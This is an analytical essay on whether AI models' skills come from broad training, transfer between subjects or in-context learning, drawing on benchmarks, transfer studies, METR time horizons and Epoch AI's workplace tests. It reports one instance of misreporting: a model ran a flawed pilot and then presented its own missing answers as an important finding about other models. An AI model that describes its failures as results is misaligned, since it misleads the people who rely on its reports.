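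Some of this advantage probably comes from saved work and not from learning. An agent that starts afresh on a compiler loses both its understanding of the language and its code, and the code would help even without that understanding. EBR-bench avoids this problem because the board resets before every playthrough and only the agent's notes survive. EdgeBench could do something similar by giving an agent a second, related task after the first twelve hours, along with its notes but none of its code. If it then did better than an agent without those notes, it would have learned something it could use again.

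### Getting worse as the tools change

Both of these tests keep the agent's surroundings the same from one attempt to the next. In a real job, the employer introduces new software, procedures and colleagues. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* imitates this by expanding the harness in stages, adding tools, written skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) or specialist agents that the main agent can call on. It contains 802 tasks in 17 sequences, and a program checks the answers.

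Some leading agents could no longer do tasks they had solved before, just because the harness had grown. The researchers measured this by backward transfer, which is the change in performance on earlier tasks after later stages. If an agent first solves 60 of 100 tasks, but only 45 of the same tasks once it has more tools, its backward transfer is −15 points. The worst result was −34.7%, after the researchers added specialist agents.

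Freezing the weights did not stop these agents from getting worse at familiar work, although its defenders often say that a model can't forget what it knows if its weights don't change. A likely reason for the decline is that each addition gives the agent more to read and more ways to choose wrongly, much as extra documents interfered with one another in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

In a second version of the test, the agents could save their experience from one stage to the next, but the gains were inconsistent. A note about which tool to use can become bad advice when a better tool becomes available. The auditors of EBR-bench also observed agents leaving contradictions in their notes, and an agent that does this may keep following the outdated advice.

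## Whether broad training generalises or each skill must be trained

An agent depends less on its own notes if its developer has already trained it on the tools it will use. AI companies buy practice environments for this training, in which a model attempts tasks in imitation software and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the result correct. The use of these environments poses a problem for defenders of pretraining and in-context learning as a route to general competence, because a model that learns well from context should be able to learn a tool from its manual.

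### Why companies build practice environments

In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why companies teach models to use Slack, an office messaging program, if an agent that can learn on the fly has arrived or soon will. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said it wants variety in training because he expects varied reinforcement learning to generalise, as varied text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. It doesn't aim to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't aim to show a model every way of putting words together. He said developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics competitions, then added programming, and are now adding many others.

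Amodei also said that mathematics contest scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks. If ten times as much training adds ten points, the next ten points require another tenfold increase. Patel was sceptical of such trends in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, citing Toby Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to one GPT generation might need a million times more computation for reinforcement learning. Whatever the computation required, a rising score on the kind of task a model trains on doesn't show that the model is getting better at anything else.

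Another defence of the environments is that companies only need to build a superhuman AI researcher, which will then work out how to make machines learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. He adds that an automated researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides for consultants, so companies that teach this skill must expect models to keep generalising badly. That inference is weak, because companies also have customers who want slides now.

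The spending also fits both views. A company would buy many environments whether it expected their variety to produce strong generalisation or thought it had to train each skill separately. The views differ over work for which nobody has built an environment, such as recognising macrophages on the slides of Patel's biologist. Amodei's approach works for her only if training on other things has prepared a model to do her job, or to learn it from the slides and corrections she gives it.

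### Experiments on transfer between subjects

Several studies from 2025 trained open models in one subject and tested them in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues first examined more than 20 models that developers had already trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. Because the developers had used different methods and data, the researchers then ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning.

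They measured transfer as the relative gain in another subject divided by the relative gain in mathematics. For example, if a model's mathematics score rises from 50 to 60 (20%) and its programming score from 40 to 44 (10%), the transfer is 0.5. The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved in other subjects too, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, probably because reinforcement learning rewards answers the model already produces and so changes less of its other behaviour.

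This supports Amodei, but a second study found that transfer depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as working out a program's output without running it) and tables. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other subjects, but they didn't improve much at logic, simulation or tables without training in the subject itself.

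Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since web text contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science but much less of the other three subjects. If they are right, practice in one area helps a model use what it already knows about another, but doesn't help much when the model knows little about that second area. Tables are the closest of the six subjects to spreadsheets, so this result gives companies a reason to build the environments Patel complains about.

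Reinforcement learning may also improve a score without adding a new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

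pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one still solves only the first. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had many. Training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce.

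Transfer is harder to measure because even random rewards can raise a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with rewards for correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Training a Qwen model can therefore raise its score by encouraging habits it already had, and an improvement in a subject left out of the training could have the same cause. Huan and colleagues used a Qwen model, as did Cheng and colleagues, so their results need repeating on other families, with random rewards as a control.

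All these models were small, and their training covered far fewer kinds of task than the leading companies now use. If transfer requires a minimum variety of tasks, as it did in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, six subjects could be too few even if thousands of environments are enough. A direct test of Amodei's prediction would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total amount of training, and test each copy on kinds of software that none of the environments imitated. If scores rose with the number of environments, that would support his prediction.

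### From checkable tasks to judgement

Amodei also claims that training on tasks with checkable results improves models at tasks without them. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation of this kind. His examples of tasks that are hard to check were planning a mission to Mars, making a basic discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. His only fundamental doubt about his forecast concerns these tasks, since generalisation might be real but incomplete. Patel thought that stressing verification at all suggested a lack of confidence in generalisation, because people become good at both kinds of task.

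Models have improved quickly at tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

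The figure of 27 hours describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, and the reliable horizon is much shorter. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve. Taking *k* = 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and 90% of the time on tasks of 3 hours. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about 16 minutes.

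Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

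Projections from such curves can also badly overestimate the length of tasks that models can complete in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections estimate task lengths from models' scores on a broader index, so that step, rather than METR's measurements, could account for some of the discrepancy.

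METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Many capable people would also fail to design an evaluation that specialists would use. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, as Amodei would expect if generalisation is real but slower than direct training.

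The speed of improvement follows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where results are easy to check. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup, but the test also has too little early data to show a change clearly.

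Companies' models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record. If skill transferred completely between the two fields, Astra should also have led in software engineering. But the differences are small and both models are near the top in both fields, so the scores are compatible with a good deal of transfer.

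### How models do at Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

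One of the failures was in learning from context. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's house style for graphics, which in principle contained what it needed, but it still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. A staff designer made a clean and simple one. Another failure was in judgement. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

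The average understates what the models can do, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. But when a result meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and correct what falls short. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including these two, met the employee standard either.

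Epoch AI's tests show that a model at the top of a broad capability index can lack skills that an ordinary employee has, even when it is given examples. They don't show that each skill needs its own training. House style and experimental planning could improve with broader training, longer reasoning or a better harness, and the tests don't separate those causes.

### Famous proofs and easy questions

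Models have gone furthest in mathematics. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

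A model can't have memorised the proof of a statement that nobody had proved, so these results rule out the crudest version of the view that models only repeat their training. They are weaker evidence that skills transfer between fields, because mathematics is unusually well suited to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Mathematicians have written down a vast number of techniques, and developers can use a proof checker to reward correct arguments, even ones nobody knew beforehand. A model could therefore become very good at mathematics without becoming good at laboratory work.

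Kelly and colleagues instead tested models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

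The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Random errors alone would cause much of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Consistency still matters to an employer, because a job can consist of hundreds of easy steps.

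Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose questions unfavourable to the models. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to people. The 86% therefore does not estimate how consistent models are on easy questions in general. People would not score 100% for consistency either, because a question qualified if most people could answer it.

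Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols. Whatever models have learned from mathematics and programming doesn't fully carry over to interpreting pictures. This is discouraging for the biologist, whose task is to distinguish similar shapes in an image, but performance on photographs of mugs and signs is weak evidence of how well a model would read her slides.

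Mollick (2026) describes the unevenness differently in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. In his experience, its gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Both accounts can be right, because Mollick judges from his own use of the model, while Kelly and colleagues chose their questions to expose simple errors.

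### Coverage, transfer and learning in context

A model might be good at many things because its developers trained it on nearly all of them (coverage), because training on some improved it at others (transfer), or because it works out what it needs from the prompt (in-context learning). All three can contribute to the same answer. For example, a model that fills in an unfamiliar tax form may have been trained on similar forms, may have become more accurate with figures through training on mathematics, and may be using the instructions on the form.

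An experiment could distinguish between these two possibilities by withholding one area from training. Suppose a developer creates an office program, so that no web page describes it, and trains three versions of one model. The scores below are invented.

| Training | Score without the manual | Score with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10% | 15% |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning on everything except office software | 30% | 55% |
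| The same, plus practice on the new program | 75% | 80% |

Without the manual, training on other tasks raises the score from 10% to 30% through transfer. Adding the manual raises it to 55% through in-context learning, and direct practice on the program raises it to 80%. The manual adds only 5 points after pretraining alone but 25 after reinforcement learning on other tasks, so most of its benefit depends on a general skill of using manuals that the model learned from those tasks. Transfer and in-context learning therefore overlap, and no formula can divide a model's competence neatly among the three causes.

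The biologist's prospects depend on the score of 55%, since nobody will build a training environment for her laboratory. If broader training raised that score towards 80%, companies could stop building an environment for each program. If it stayed at 55%, Patel would be right that companies have to train each skill.

Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading models, because companies don't publish their training data or the list of environments they have bought. They can only look for signs that training covered the material being tested. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this for MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. By a conservative test, 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data, and in the worst subject two thirds had. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by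 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and in ethics.

The average loss of 7 points suggests that models owe part of their score to familiar wording, but they keep most of it when the questions are reworded. Such checks can detect a leaked question but not a thousand practice questions of the same type that a supplier wrote in private. Training on those questions would also count as coverage, and rewording the test would not remove the gains.

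Researchers get around some of this by testing models on material that didn't exist when they were trained, or by checking whether a model improves during the test, as EBR-bench does. New material rules out memorised answers but not practice on similar tasks. Improvement during a test is good evidence of in-context learning, but it doesn't show where the model's starting level came from. Researchers can run the full experiment on open models with published training data, but only at a smaller scale, where transfer may be weaker. A leading company could run it without disclosing its data. It would have to leave one kind of software out of training, say which, and publish the scores with and without the manual.
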